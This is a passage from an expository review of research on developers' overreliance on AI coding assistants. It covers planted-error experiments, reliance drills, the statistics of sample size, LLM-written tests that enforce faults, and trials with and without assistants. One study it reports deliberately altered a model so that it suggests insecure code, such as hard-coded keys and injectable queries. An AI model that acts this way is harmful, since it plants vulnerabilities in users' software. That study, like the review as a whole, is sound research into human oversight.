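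The researchers had altered the model behind both tools to suggest insecure code for these tasks. They planted four flaws, two of them in the encryption task. Code with any of these flaws still works, so a developer who only ran it would see nothing wrong.

| Flaw | Accepted from the generation tool | Accepted from the completion tool | Written by developers with no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the code | 90% | 40% | 44% |
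| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| Database query open to attack | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| System command open to attack | 70% | 30% | 20% |

The last column shows why such experiments need a group without the tool. Nine of the ten developers without an AI tool also wrote a vulnerable database query, so the suggestion probably did little harm in that task, even though 90% of the generation group accepted it. The harm is much clearer for the weak encryption mode. Eight of the ten developers in the generation group accepted it, while only one of the nine who finished the task without a tool chose it. Several of the others had copied a secure example from the web.

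Some developers in the completion group never saw the insecure suggestions, so the group's figures are not quite false-acceptance rates. Half the group pasted in code from the web, and the tool made no suggestion when they did. If only six of the ten saw a particular flaw and three accepted it, f would be 50%, not 30%. The generation group has the same problem to a lesser degree, because one developer did the website task without the tool. Researchers can avoid this by recording how many developers saw each planted error and dividing by that number.

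Oh and colleagues also had no matching set of secure suggestions, so they could not count false alarms. At least one participant would presumably have rejected secure code too. He turned down the insecure code in two tasks because he wasn't sure that the tool worked, and said he would have been happy to use the suggestions if he had known it did.

Twelve of the 30 developers worked in security, and they did no better than the rest. None of the eight who had an AI tool ended up with a secure encryption key. Most told the interviewers they knew about the general risks but had focused on getting the program to work in the time available.

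The setting may explain some of that. The researchers asked participants to imagine that they were building a real application, but everybody received $12 and nobody's data was at risk. Low stakes would tend to raise f. The researchers also hid the study's purpose, but some of the security specialists suspected that it was about security, which would tend to lower f. The figures are also imprecise because each group had only ten people. Nine acceptances out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

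The tools in this study are now very old, but that matters less than it would in a study of how good assistants are, because the researchers chose what the tools suggested. Developers may have changed since 2023, because they have had several more years both to learn when to trust an assistant and to get used to accepting its code.

### Larger experiments

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) had a much larger sample and used both right and wrong outputs. The researchers asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision of the kind GitHub lets people accept with a single click. They varied how complex the code was and whether a label attributed it to a person or to AI.

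*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the label had no statistically supported effect on developers' decisions, but that developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This fits the idea that people rely more on an assistant when checking takes more effort. It is also a reason to plant errors in code of realistic complexity, since an experiment with ten-line functions may understate f for the large changes that agents make.

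The result for the label contrasts with what developers say they would do. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written pull request if they still had doubts about it, while 19.4% said the same of one written by a person. Developers may not apply this stricter standard when they review a specific piece of code. Alternatively, authorship may matter more for a whole pull request, where a reviewer can ask who will maintain the code, than for a single revision. Khojah and colleagues' reviewers looked at code for longer when it had an AI label, so a label can affect checking without changing the final decision.

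In the largest planted-error experiment, which Anthropic reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers stopped a plainly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, giving an f of 86.4%. Anthropic did not report how often the same testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 13.6% of those too, they could not tell harmless commands from dangerous ones. If they refused 1%, their d′ would be about 1.2, meaning they had some ability to recognise danger even though they usually allowed the dangerous command. The testers also had nothing at stake, since they were not working on their own projects and the command could not run.

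### Reliance drills

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose planting errors in people's everyday work. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly worsens an AI system's output and checks whether the user accepts it. The drills resemble phishing tests, in which companies send fake scam emails to their own staff.

The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to plant and how much harm it could do. After the drill, it checks for damage and helps people who accepted the mistake. Hunter and colleagues give the example of doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. One draft in a thousand might contain a small medical error. The software would block all the doctor's emails during the drill so that the error could not reach a patient. A doctor who tried to send the faulty draft would immediately learn of the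 error, and doctors could suspend drills if something urgent came up. Where misleading someone is always too dangerous, as in the control of nuclear weapons, the organisation should run drills only in a training environment.

A code editor could replace one correct suggestion with a faulty version, then reveal the error and restore the original before the developer commits the file. Undoing the error is harder with a coding agent, which may build several edits on top of the planted one. An agent's edits also usually take effect before the developer reviews them, so a faulty command or database change could do immediate damage. A company would be safer running experiments with agents on a copy of the project.

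Hunter and colleagues acknowledge several objections. Employees may become anxious if they know that their tools could give them a planted error at any moment, and morale may suffer. They may also start rejecting good output, or avoid the drills by using AI tools that the company doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues propose debriefing people after each drill, explaining that the AI is still useful, and watching for effects on morale and mental health.

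Consent is as difficult here as it is with workplace logs. The company could make the deception milder by announcing that drills will take place without saying when, though this won't satisfy a developer who objects to an employer deliberately making a tool worse. After the announcement, people would check more than they used to, but if the drills are permanent, the extra checking becomes part of how they normally work.

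Drills are also a poor way to judge individuals. A careful developer who accepts 10% of planted errors (f = 10%) has a 65% chance of accepting at least one in ten drills. Hunter and colleagues suggest starting with a simple warning and requiring a course for people who keep failing, but even repeated failures may reflect harder errors or bad luck. Accepting a planted error also doesn't show overreliance as they define it, because they count someone as overreliant only if that person would have solved the problem better alone. For example, most of the developers in Oh and colleagues' study would have written the vulnerable database query even without the assistant.

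Hunter and colleagues outline a randomised trial with at least 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce overreliance. They report no results, so it is too early to assume that they do.

### How many errors a study needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a training course reduces f from 30% to 20%. It assigns developers at random to take the course or not, then shows both groups planted errors. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that the study has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false positive if it doesn't. The number of wrong outputs that each group must judge is approximately:

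n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂))]² ÷ (f₁ − f₂)²

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two rates and m is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With rates of 0.30 and 0.20, the formula gives about 293 wrong outputs per group. If one output in ten is wrong, each group has to judge about 2,930 outputs. At two minutes each, this takes almost 100 hours of developers' time per group.

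This calculation treats every decision as independent, as if 293 different developers each judged one error. In practice each developer judges several, and their decisions resemble one another because some people are consistently more careful. Ten decisions by one person therefore contain less information than ten decisions by ten people. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by:

1 + (k − 1) × r

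where k is the number of planted errors per developer and r is the correlation between decisions by the same developer. If each developer judges 10 errors and the correlation is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9 and each group needs about 557 wrong outputs.

| Planted errors per developer | Wrong outputs per group | Developers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 293 | 293 |
| 10 | 557 | 56 |
| 40 | 1,436 | 36 |

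Showing each developer more errors soon stops making a study more sensitive. With a correlation of 0.1, a study needs about 30 developers per group to detect a fall from 30% to 20%, however many errors each one judges. Oh and colleagues had ten per group, which was enough to detect the very large gap between their two tools but would almost certainly have missed a fall of that size.

Testing the same developers under every condition can reduce the number needed, because a careful developer is then careful in all of them. Tufano and colleagues planned for each developer to do one review in each of three conditions, but only 18 of the 29 completed all three. This design would not suit the training course, since people can't forget what they have learned.

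Waiting for natural errors would take far more work than planting them. At an error rate of 2%, finding 557 wrong outputs would mean auditing about 27,850 outputs for each group. A reliance drill needs no audit of the planted errors, but it can be slow. If 200 developers each see 50 outputs a day and one output in a thousand contains a planted error, the company plants 10 errors a day and needs about six weeks to collect 300.

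The planted errors are also a sample of the mistakes an assistant can make. In Oh and colleagues' no-tool group, between 11% and 90% of developers wrote a given flaw, depending on the flaw. If every participant in the training study sees the same ten errors, the company learns only whether the course helps with those ten. To learn whether it helps with the assistant's mistakes in general, the company should give different developers different errors, drawn from a large collection, and include the variation between errors in the analysis.

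## Overreliance on generated tests and assertions

Assistants also write the tests that are supposed to catch wrong code after a developer has accepted it. If the developer accepts a wrong test, the faulty code may pass, and the test may fail later when somebody corrects the code.

### The test oracle

*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, divides a test into two parts. The test prefix sets up the situation and runs the code. The **test oracle** expresses the expected behaviour, usually as an assertion. In `assert apply_discount(50, 10) == 45`, the function call is the prefix and `== 45` is the oracle.

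An assistant can write the prefix by looking at the code, but the number 45 has to come from the online shop's rules. Suppose the assistant instead reads the faulty line `return price - percent` and works out what it returns. It will then write:

`assert apply_discount(50, 10) == 40`

This test passes and records 40 as the right price. When a developer later corrects the function, it returns 45 and the test fails. The developer then has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong, and may undo the correction.

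Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, sort tests into four kinds by running each one on a faulty and a correct version of the code. The discount function gives an example of each:

| Kind of test | Example | On the faulty function | On the correct function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | `apply_discount(50, 10) == 45` | Fails | Passes |
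| Fault-enforcing | `apply_discount(50, 10) == 40` | Passes | Fails |
| Weak | `apply_discount(100, 10) == 90` | Passes | Passes |
| Invalid | `apply_discount(50, 10) == 55` | Fails | Fails |

Many test generators keep only tests that pass on the current code, because they can't tell whether a failing test has found a bug or expects the wrong value. If the code is faulty, this rule discards every test that reveals the fault and keeps the tests that expect the faulty behavior. The developer then has to notice that an expected value, such as a price of 40, is wrong.

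### How well programmers judge assertions

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well programmers judge whether assertions are correct. They recruited 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, and chose 26 short functions from HumanEval, a set of exercises for testing language models. Each function had one right and one wrong assertion, both written by a language model. The assertions were postconditions, which state what must be true of the result for any input. An assertion counted as wrong if it failed for at least one correct result.

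One function returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returns [1], but the wrong assertion gives [1, 1] as the expected result. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the right one recognised that it was right.

Participants judged up to ten assertions each and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. They were told to assume the function itself was correct.

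| | Right assertions | Wrong assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time when judged correctly | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time when misjudged | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

Average confidence was about 4 in all four cases, so participants were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their correct ones. Programming experience did not detectably improve accuracy.

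These results give a true-acceptance rate (h) of 0.74 and a false-acceptance rate (f) of 0.51. They correspond to a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about −0.3, so participants could barely tell correct assertions from incorrect ones and tended to accept assertions. Without that bias, they would have judged about 62% of both correct and incorrect assertions accurately. Warning people to be more suspicious would therefore mostly replace wrongly accepted assertions with wrongly rejected ones.

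Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be inclined to accept AI suggestions, or that finding an error may be harder than confirming that there isn't one. The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would accept a colleague's wrong assertions just as often.

The researchers also varied the comment that explained each assertion:

- **Exact:** the comment meant the same as the assertion.
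- **Over-specified:** it added a requirement that the assertion didn't check.
- **Under-specified:** it left out something that the assertion did check.
- **Incorrect:** it did both.
- **None:** there was no comment.

Comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were exact. Under-specified comments seemed to do harm. Participants were less accurate with them than with exact comments, and more confident (4.25 out of 5) than with no comment (3.99). The drop in accuracy is the weaker finding and could easily be due to chance, because its p-value was 0.037 and Kaufman and Murali did not correct for comparing several kinds of comment.

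They then asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each, all with exact comments. Some compared the assertion with the function's description clause by clause, or traced the logic step by step. Others tried inputs for which the assertion should pass or fail, or relied on intuition. The programmers used intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements and got 7 of those wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38.

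In 18 of the 29 cases where participants judged an assertion to be wrong, they had worked out an input that would make it fail, mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. This may explain why people in the main experiment spent longer on the wrong assertions they caught. If so, making everyone spend another 26 seconds would not necessarily help, because the extra time was spent confirming suspicions that people who missed the errors never had.

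The think-aloud group got 78% right, compared with roughly 60% in the main experiment, even though the researchers deliberately included three functions with especially large gaps between the two kinds of assertion. Having to explain their reasoning may have made participants more careful, but a group of ten is too small to be sure.

The rates from the main experiment may not apply to everyday work. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and newer models make fewer mistakes, though those mistakes may be harder to spot. The functions were short exercises, and Kaufman and Murali expect people to do worse on more complex code. Half of the assertions were wrong, which probably lowered f. But ordinary tests often compare one call with one value, as in `== 40`, and participants did better on assertions that contained an arithmetic equality.

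This task also differs from reviewing tests for code that may be faulty. Kaufman and Murali's participants could use the function as a guide to the right answer, but doing so would mislead someone reviewing `apply_discount(50, 10) == 40`. *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests*, a 2017 experiment, came closer to that situation. Its researchers planted faults in the code, such as an "and" in place of an "or", and asked participants to judge generated tests against a written specification.

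### How many accepted assertions are wrong

The share of accepted assertions that are wrong depends on h, f and the share of right assertions among those the developer sees (a):

wrong share of accepted assertions = f(1 − a) ÷ [h × a + f(1 − a)]

With h = 0.74 and f = 0.51, every 100 assertions would turn out as follows:

| Right assertions shown | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Wrong share of accepted |
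|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 67 | 5 | 7% |
| 50 | 37 | 26 | 41% |

If 90 of 100 generated assertions are right, a developer who reviews them catches 5 of the 10 wrong ones but also discards 23 right ones, so the share of wrong assertions falls only from 10% to 7%. The review may still be worthwhile, because an assistant can quickly write another test, whereas a wrong one may keep a bug from being fixed for years.

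Even if each assertion has only a 7% chance of being wrong, a developer who accepts 20 of them has a 77% chance of accepting at least one wrong assertion, assuming the mistakes are independent. But an assistant that misunderstands the discount rule may write several wrong assertions at once, so the mistakes would be concentrated in fewer sets of tests.

### Coverage and mutation testing

A passing test may be weak or fault-enforcing, so researchers need another way to judge its quality. One common measure is coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. But the discount function has only one line, so all four tests in the first table give it 100% coverage, as would a test that called the function and asserted nothing.

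*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) shows that line coverage can be a poor measure of how well tests detect bugs. The study compared tests written by a language model with tests written by people for real bugs in Python projects. Line coverage was 84.8% for one group and 88.5% for the other, a difference that could be due to chance, but one group detected far more bugs than the other.

Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests catch mistakes. A program makes small changes to correct code, producing faulty versions called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. A test catches a mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the mutant. Here are three mutants of the correct line, `return price * (1 - percent / 100)`:

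| Mutant returns | Test with a price of 100 and 10% off | Test with a price of 50 and 10% off |
|---|---|---|
| `price * (1 + percent / 100)` | Caught (110, not 90) | Caught (55, not 45) |
| `price - percent` | Missed (90) | Caught (40, not 45) |
| `price * (1 - 10 / 100)` | Missed (90) | Missed (45) |

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch. Here, the first test catches one in three and the second catches two in three. Neither catches the last mutant, which always takes off 10%, because both tests use a 10% discount. Some changes, such as swapping the two sides of a multiplication, don't affect the result. No test can catch these "equivalent" mutants, so researchers try to exclude them.

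A high mutation score does not show that a test is right. If the original function wrongly returns `price - percent`, the incorrect assertion `apply_discount(50, 10) == 40` passes on it and catches a mutant that returns `price + percent`. To get ground truth for a test, researchers therefore need to know both whether it passes on a trustworthy version of the code and how many faulty versions it catches. Mutants are also often simpler than the mistakes people and assistants make.

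Developers' impressions are a poor substitute for a mutation score, which evaluates assertions using faulty versions of the code. Kaufman and Murali's participants rated how completely each assertion described its function. For correct assertions, the correlation between these ratings and the mutation score was only 0.18. The researchers conclude that people can distinguish stronger assertions from weaker ones, which is true on average, but a correlation this low gives little help in choosing between two particular tests.

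### Tests written from faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how faulty code in a conversation affects the tests a model then writes, in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five language models, most of them small, attempt programming exercises and kept the wrong solutions that failed at most half of the exercise's own tests. In one condition, a model wrote tests in the same conversation as the faulty solution, as a developer might ask a coding agent to do. In another, it wrote them in a new conversation that included only the task description.

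The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the model had seen the code and 25% when it hadn't. Coverage was about 97% in both conditions. Giving the model the task description along with the code hardly helped, and neither did asking it to reason step by step or check its own tests.

Models seem to treat what the code does as what it should do. In an example from *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model rejected an assertion because a method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) had five models generate oracles from written requirements without access to the code. For ten real bugs, the oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program.

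Charoosaei and colleagues studied the problem in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They planted faults in 145 past pull requests, keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed but another test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote a test for each faulty version.

| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
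| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

A tool that kept only passing tests would discard those that reveal the fault, along with invalid ones. Of the tests it then showed to developers, between 11% (Qiskit) and 29% (pandas) would enforce the fault, and none would reveal it. These figures apply only to changes that contain a fault. If one change in twenty contained a fault, the share of tests enforcing one would be far lower across all changes.

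Between 37% and 57% of fault-enforcing tests asserted that the code should raise an error, compared with 3% to 9% of fault-revealing tests. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call failed, and the generated test asserted that it should fail. A reviewer who asked why an ordinary call should raise an error would have a good chance of finding the fault, so such tests deserve a closer look.

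The researchers then followed the fault-enforcing tests through later pull requests, reinserting the same fault into each new version of the code. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. Almost all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests exposed the fault at some point in 36% of cases in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

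The simulation shows that ordinary changes to a project rarely expose a fault-enforcing test. It left out users who report the bug and developers who reread the test, so we can't infer from it how long such a test would last in practice.

### What Meta's acceptance figures count

Meta's early experience shows how hard it is to judge tests by whether engineers accept them. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda et al., 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, a tool that added tests to existing test classes (files that group the tests for one component). It kept a new test only if the test compiled, passed five times in a row and increased coverage. Meta tried the tool in late 2023 during "test-a-thons", events for improving the tests of Instagram and Facebook.

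The paper's summary reports that engineers accepted 73% of the tool's recommendations and that it improved 11.5% of the test classes to which it was applied. The two percentages have different denominators:

| What it counts | Figures in the paper | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted, out of those engineers accepted or rejected | 196 of 265 | 74% |
| Recommendations accepted, out of all those submitted | 196 of 339 | 58% |
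| Test classes improved, out of all those the tool tried | 196 of 1,979 | 10% |

The 73% therefore seems to exclude 61 recommendations that nobody reviewed and 13 that the team withdrew. The third figure is about 10% in the main text, slightly below the 11.5% in the summary. In one trial, two researchers also looked through the recommendations before engineers saw them, which probably raised the acceptance rate.

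These percentages don't measure how many accepted tests were right. The tool discarded any test that failed on the existing code, including any that had found a bug. Alshahwan and colleagues knowingly made this choice because a failing test was more likely to contain a wrong assertion and they wanted a fully automatic process.

They give reasons for five rejections. Two tests contained no assertion, two checked more than one thing, and one tested something trivial. No engineer rejected any of these tests for expecting the wrong result. Perhaps all the expected results were right, or perhaps engineers were mainly checking whether the tests were well written, but we can't tell which from the acceptance rate.

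*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati and Robert, 2025) describes a later tool that generated tests to catch specific mutants. Engineers accepted 73% of its tests. They judged only 36% relevant to privacy, the tool's purpose, but found many of the others useful for different reasons. Engineers can therefore have good reasons to accept tests even when the acceptance rate is a poor measure of whether the tool does its intended job.

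Meta has since tried tests that are meant to fail. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated tests that passed on the old code and failed on a proposed change. Automated filters, including language models, removed likely false alarms. The team then asked 41 engineers whether the change in behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures.

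Most of the warnings were false alarms, but engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss one. They are also better placed to answer this question than to judge whether an assertion is correct, because the author of a change usually knows what it was meant to do. However, the 8 in 41 figure depends on their answers, so if an engineer wrongly dismissed a real bug, the study counted it as a false alarm.

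### Tests by agents and people in open-source projects

Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed signs of a coding agent with 95,759 that didn't, all from 391 Java repositories. Overall, the two groups changed tests about equally often (60.1% and 59.4%). Within the same repository and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request changed tests were 1.65 times higher with an agent. This difference doesn't show in the overall figures because projects vary in both how much they test and how much they use agents.

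Pull requests with agents added tests more often, but modified and deleted them less often. This could let wrong tests build up, since a fault-enforcing test remains until somebody modifies or deletes it. New tests were more likely to contain an oracle when an agent was involved. The researchers found no difference in how well tests covered the changed code in the 95 repositories they could build.

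Agents' tests often leave coverage unchanged. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) looked at agents' pull requests that changed both code and tests. The agents' tests raised coverage of the changed code in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. Some tests that didn't raise coverage may still be useful, because a test can add a better assertion for a line that other tests already run.

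In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) examined 179,732 agent-written and 24,941 human-written files without running them. They classed 85.4% of agents' assertions and 88.1% of people's as strong, meaning they checked something specific. Agents' tests tried a wider range of special inputs than people's, such as zero and empty lists, but more often used files or random values, which can make a test pass one day and fail the next.

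The comparison of assertions is unreliable. The researchers acknowledge that their software could not read assertions in the style of pytest, a popular Python testing tool. It found assertions in only 7% of the human files and 16% of the agents' files. The scheme can also class a wrong assertion as strong. For example, a check that `apply_discount(50, 10)` equals 40 would count as strong because it tests for an exact value.

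None of these comparisons measured whether the expected results were right, so they cannot show whether agents write more fault-enforcing tests than people do. People may still find more bugs with an assistant's help. *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) repeated a testing experiment from more than a decade earlier with participants who could use a language model. They wrote significantly more tests and found more defects than the original participants. Other changes in tools and training between the two experiments may explain part of the improvement, and the number of defects found does not measure how many wrong tests participants accepted.

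## Trials that compare work with and without an assistant

Researchers can measure an assistant's effect with a randomised experiment that compares developers' speed or understanding, or the defects or security of their code, with and without the assistant.

A trial like this measures the assistant's total effect, which combines the mistakes it introduces, the mistakes it prevents and any change in how people work. Suppose 20 of 100 developers get the discount function wrong when they write it themselves. Another 100 have an assistant that suggests the right line to 80 of them and the wrong line, `return price - percent`, to the other 20, and they all accept the suggestion. Each group produces 20 faulty functions, so the trial shows no effect on defects, even though the false-acceptance rate (f) is 100%.

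A harmful total effect would not prove overreliance either. Developers with an assistant might make more mistakes because they skipped a web search that would have led them to a better method, or because writing prompts left less time for testing. To distinguish overreliance from these other causes, researchers need to know which of the assistant's outputs were wrong and what developers did with them.

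### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known trial tested tools from early 2025, so its result is now dated. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

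Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The 19% estimate adjusts for task difficulty, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Without this adjustment, the average times differed by 34%.

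Misjudging how much time an assistant saved is different from overreliance, which means accepting its wrong output. Suppose a developer asks for a discount function, spends 20 minutes checking and rejecting three wrong versions, then writes it by hand in five minutes. The developer may wrongly believe that the assistant saved time, but did not accept any wrong code. A developer can also judge the time saved correctly and still accept a bug.

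In this trial, part of the slowdown seems to have come from checking and rejecting the AI's output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the generations in Cursor, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes. The developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and 75% said they read every line of it. The quality of their pull requests looked similar with and without AI.

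None of this shows that f was low, because the researchers did not judge whether each generation was right.

Misjudged speed can still affect how people use a tool. The developers could work without AI on any task, so they could have stopped using it if they had known it was slowing them down. Becker and colleagues suggest that optimism led the developers to use it too much. Ibrahim and colleagues' broader definition of overreliance might include that choice, but deciding when to use an assistant is different from deciding whether to accept its wrong output.

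### Why METR changed the design

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks by 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more, so both are consistent with no effect.

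METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent ran, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

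A trial can miss a large effect if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has six tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and four that each take ten hours without it and two with it. AI would cut the total from 52 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the trial will find no effect.

METR's data contain some evidence of this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. METR thinks its own estimates probably understate the speed-up. The missing tasks are a serious loss for research on overreliance, because developers would probably have delegated them most fully.

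METR is considering several other designs, including shorter experiments with higher pay and experiments in which everyone does the same task. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more might refuse to take part, and the experiment would need more people to detect the same effect.

Surveys avoid the problem of getting people to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. Such answers can't replace a trial, because the developers in the 2025 trial thought they had been faster with AI when they had been slower.

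### When another developer inherits the code

A mistake that a developer accepts from an assistant may not cause trouble until someone else has to change the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested for these delayed effects with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a deliberately poor Java application for finding recipes, with or without AI. In the second, new participants, each given the code of a randomly chosen first-phase participant, extended it without AI.

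In the first phase, developers with AI had a median completion time 30.7% shorter than those without it. This comparison was not randomised, because the researchers assigned people partly according to whether they liked working with AI. The group without AI also contained more advanced Java developers, which the researchers allowed for in part of their analysis.

In the second phase, there was no significant difference between AI-assisted code and code written without AI in how long people took to extend it or in the quality of the finished code. On average, people who inherited AI-assisted code were slightly faster and finished with slightly better code, but the gain in quality was significant only when the first developer habitually used AI.

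This is reassuring but weak evidence that AI did no harm. The researchers wanted 128 people in the second phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation). If about half the 151 participants were in that phase, the chance was below 60%. Nearly half the participants did not finish in one sitting, so many of the times are their own estimates.

The researchers also excluded any solution that failed the acceptance tests. This makes sense in a study of how easy working code is to change, but it removes the most obvious cases of developers accepting wrong output. The remaining solutions could still contain subtler bugs, which the researchers did not count.

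### Learning and understanding

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied what people learn when they use an assistant. The researchers randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them, then took a quiz on the library without AI.

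The AI group scored lower on the quiz by 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). With 26 people per group, the true difference could be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, but the paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though four people in the other group ran out of time on the second task.

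The assistant could write correct code for both tasks. Under the two-by-two table, a participant who pasted in that code would have relied on the assistant appropriately, but might still have learned little. The trial shows that an assistant can reduce developers' understanding even when they accept no incorrect code.

Less understanding could lead to overreliance later. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which test the skills people need to spot mistakes in an assistant's code. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which may have been good practice. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, and they did not test whether the AI group later accepted more wrong code.

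They also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
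| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did much better, but the groups were very small. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers.

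That review also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with the opposite overall result. Among 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains again came mainly from people who had asked for explanations. Assistants therefore don't always reduce learning, and the effect may depend on how people use them.

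*More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understood the code they had just produced, whereas Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge of a library. The paper covers six runs of the same experiment, with 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each person did one task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, in random order, and had up to 75 minutes for each. The tasks included writing a program to manage a gift list and adding features to a Snake game.

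The researchers scored each program out of 100 for how much of the task it completed. The median was 84 with AI and 35 without. A language model then generated questions about each participant's code, such as where the code checked that a number was above some limit. Participants could look at their code while answering but could not use AI. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% for programs written with AI and 100% for programs written without it.

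Each task had between four and nine usable questions, and a drop of 12.5 percentage points is about one question in eight. People also completed much more of the task with AI, so they probably had more code to understand. The researchers adjusted for the task and the person's experience, but not for the amount of code. Part of the drop may therefore reflect longer programs rather than a poorer grasp of each line.

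The analysis leaves out 21 of the original 90 participants, including eight who had written too little code to generate questions from. If most of these people had got stuck while working without AI, excluding them would have made unaided work look better than it was.

### Security

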